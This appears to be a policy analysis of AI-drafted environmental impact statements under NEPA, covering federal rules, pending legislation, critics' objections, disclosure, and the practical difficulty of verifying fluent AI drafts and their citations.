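The Interior Department has the clearest policy on AI in environmental reviews. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a guide from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes an order from Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that promotes AI for permitting, among other uses. The order requires a "human in the loop" and tells staff to maintain oversight. That human could be a specialist who checks every citation or a manager who skims the summary before signing, so the protection depends on how each office applies the requirement.

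Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI. The Department of the Interior (2025) uses the White House budget office's definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, or with legal or binding effect. These uses need an independent review before the department accepts the risk. A drafting agent might not qualify as high-impact, because officials can argue that they based their decision on the finished EIS and their own judgement, though this argument is weaker if staff barely changed the agent's draft.

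The public may not see the results of such reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to release impact assessments of its high-impact AI tools, according to *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) by PEER, which represents public employees who work on environmental issues. PEER and a partner group appealed the refusal in September.

Congress has also considered H.R. 4503, the ePermit Act, which would let agencies use AI to help draft EISs under human oversight, check whether applications are complete, and decide whether a categorical exclusion applies. The Senate version promotes a "digital-first" approach and "technology-assisted evaluation" of environmental effects, according to FedScoop. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

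The permitting act of December 2026, a separate law, changes the permitting requirements of four environmental statutes, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project will have 150 days to sue. In October, Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reported that the Senate bill would send more permit lawsuits straight to appeals courts, though lawyers doubted this would always speed them up. Anyone starting an EIS now should check the page limits and deadlines against the text of the new act.

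A shorter period for lawsuits helps agencies by giving opponents less time to find errors in a long document. But 150 days could be plenty for opponents who use AI. In *Beyond the hype*, a talk to environmental professionals, Schramm (2026) predicts that opponents will use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search whole administrative records for contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

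### Should AI write whole sections?

In her talk, Schramm, an environmental consultant, lists drafting full NEPA sections among the "frivolous" uses of AI, alongside replacing expert judgement. Her main objection is that a language model neither visits the site nor takes responsibility for what it writes. She accepts AI for formatting, exploring data, and summarising large datasets if someone reviews the result. She also reports that agencies already receive AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect regulatory references and generic content, but doesn't say how many.

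The experts' grading in DraftNEPABench partly answers Schramm's objection, because they judged some of Claude Code's drafts to be at least as good as the published sections. A description of Los Alamos that mostly updates a 2015 document doesn't require a new site visit, whoever writes it. A ban on AI-drafted full sections therefore looks too broad. Schramm's objection is much stronger for sections that predict effects, where a well-written paragraph can hide the fact that no analysis was done.

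Schramm also complains that technology companies build these tools with little help from people who understand NEPA. DraftNEPABench did involve NEPA specialists, so the complaint doesn't apply to the benchmark itself, but the specialists tested finished products and didn't help design the agents.

Even people who disagree with her about full sections can use her practical rule, which is not to use AI output unless you can explain how it was generated, verify its sources independently, and defend it in a public record. An agency could meet the last two conditions by having the agent give a page number for every fact and having a specialist check each one. The first condition is harder to meet because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular sentence. A log of the files the agent opened and the searches it ran would be a reasonable substitute, since a court cares more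 about whether the evidence supports the sentence than about how it was written.

### Disclosure and old documents

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, wants agencies to disclose when they use AI and to keep human experts responsible for legal and scientific judgements. After watching a webinar on PermitAI, it accepted that better search tools could help the public as well as agencies. Its main concern is that AI tools will repeat mistakes from old reviews, such as weak treatment of subsistence hunting and fishing or of consultation with tribes. The webinar's presenters acknowledged that PermitAI doesn't track whether a document has been through a lawsuit, was found inadequate by a court, or contains outdated information.

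Boon Sheridan of the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, who used to work at the Council on Environmental Quality, takes a more favourable view in Inside EPA's *With Hill Talks In Limbo, Groups Step Up Efforts To Use AI* (2025). He calls PermitAI's collection "trusted data" because agencies had published the documents and the reviews had passed legal scrutiny. He adds that the AI does early work for a person to review and doesn't make the decision.

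Sheridan is too confident about the documents. Most reviews never reach a judge, so publication doesn't prove they were legally sound, and some projects in the collection have ended up in court. The Alaskan group's proposal to track this information is sensible, and PNNL has already collected some of the data it would need. Fred Wagner of the engineering firm Jacobs also cautions in the same article that old reviews may contain useful facts but be poor models for the much shorter documents that agencies now want.

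Disclosing AI use has a drawback for agencies, because it shows opponents where to look. Beveridge & Diamond warns that opponents may exploit doubts about AI even when a document has no errors. The firm still advises documenting AI use thoroughly and making it explainable to outsiders, so that the record shows people made the decisions. Hiding AI use could also backfire if a fabricated citation later revealed it.

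An EIS would be much more transparent if it included a short note naming the sections that AI helped to draft and the specialist who checked each one. Agencies usually keep internal drafts out of the administrative record, so without the note the public might never learn how much of the text came from a model.

### Can a reviewer check a fluent draft?

Supporters of AI drafting rely heavily on human review, but they also argue that agencies need AI because they are short of staff. Inside EPA mentions rapid staff turnover as a problem AI could ease, and Beveridge & Diamond points to staff cuts. These arguments conflict because an office that has lost its only groundwater specialist can get a groundwater section from an agent in ten minutes but has nobody left who can tell whether it is right.

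Even a qualified reviewer will find it hard to catch errors in an agent's draft. Someone writing a section learns the sources along the way and may notice that a survey missed the breeding season or that two reports disagree, but a reviewer who receives a finished draft sees only what the agent included. The draft is also likely to read smoothly even where it is wrong.

If a section contains 40 facts and checking each against its source takes five minutes, the whole check takes more than three hours. That could use up much of the 1 to 5 hours that OpenAI says an agent can save. A human draft needs checking too, but its author can usually say where each number came from.

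Checking a sample of citations is faster but leaves uncertainty. Suppose an EIS has 600 citations, and a reviewer checks 50 at random and finds nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 6% (3 ÷ 50), or 36 bad citations. That may be acceptable for background facts, but one of the 36 could be the study behind a main conclusion, such as the finding on salmon. A reviewer should therefore check every source for the main conclusions and sample the rest.

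Software can confirm that each cited report exists and is in the agency's files, and that a quoted number appears on the stated page. These checks would have caught the two nonexistent articles in the HHS notices and probably the three cited to the wrong journals. It is harder to check whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it, and a second AI model might misread the study in the same way as the first. A specialist still needs to read the reports cited for the conclusions most likely to end up in court.
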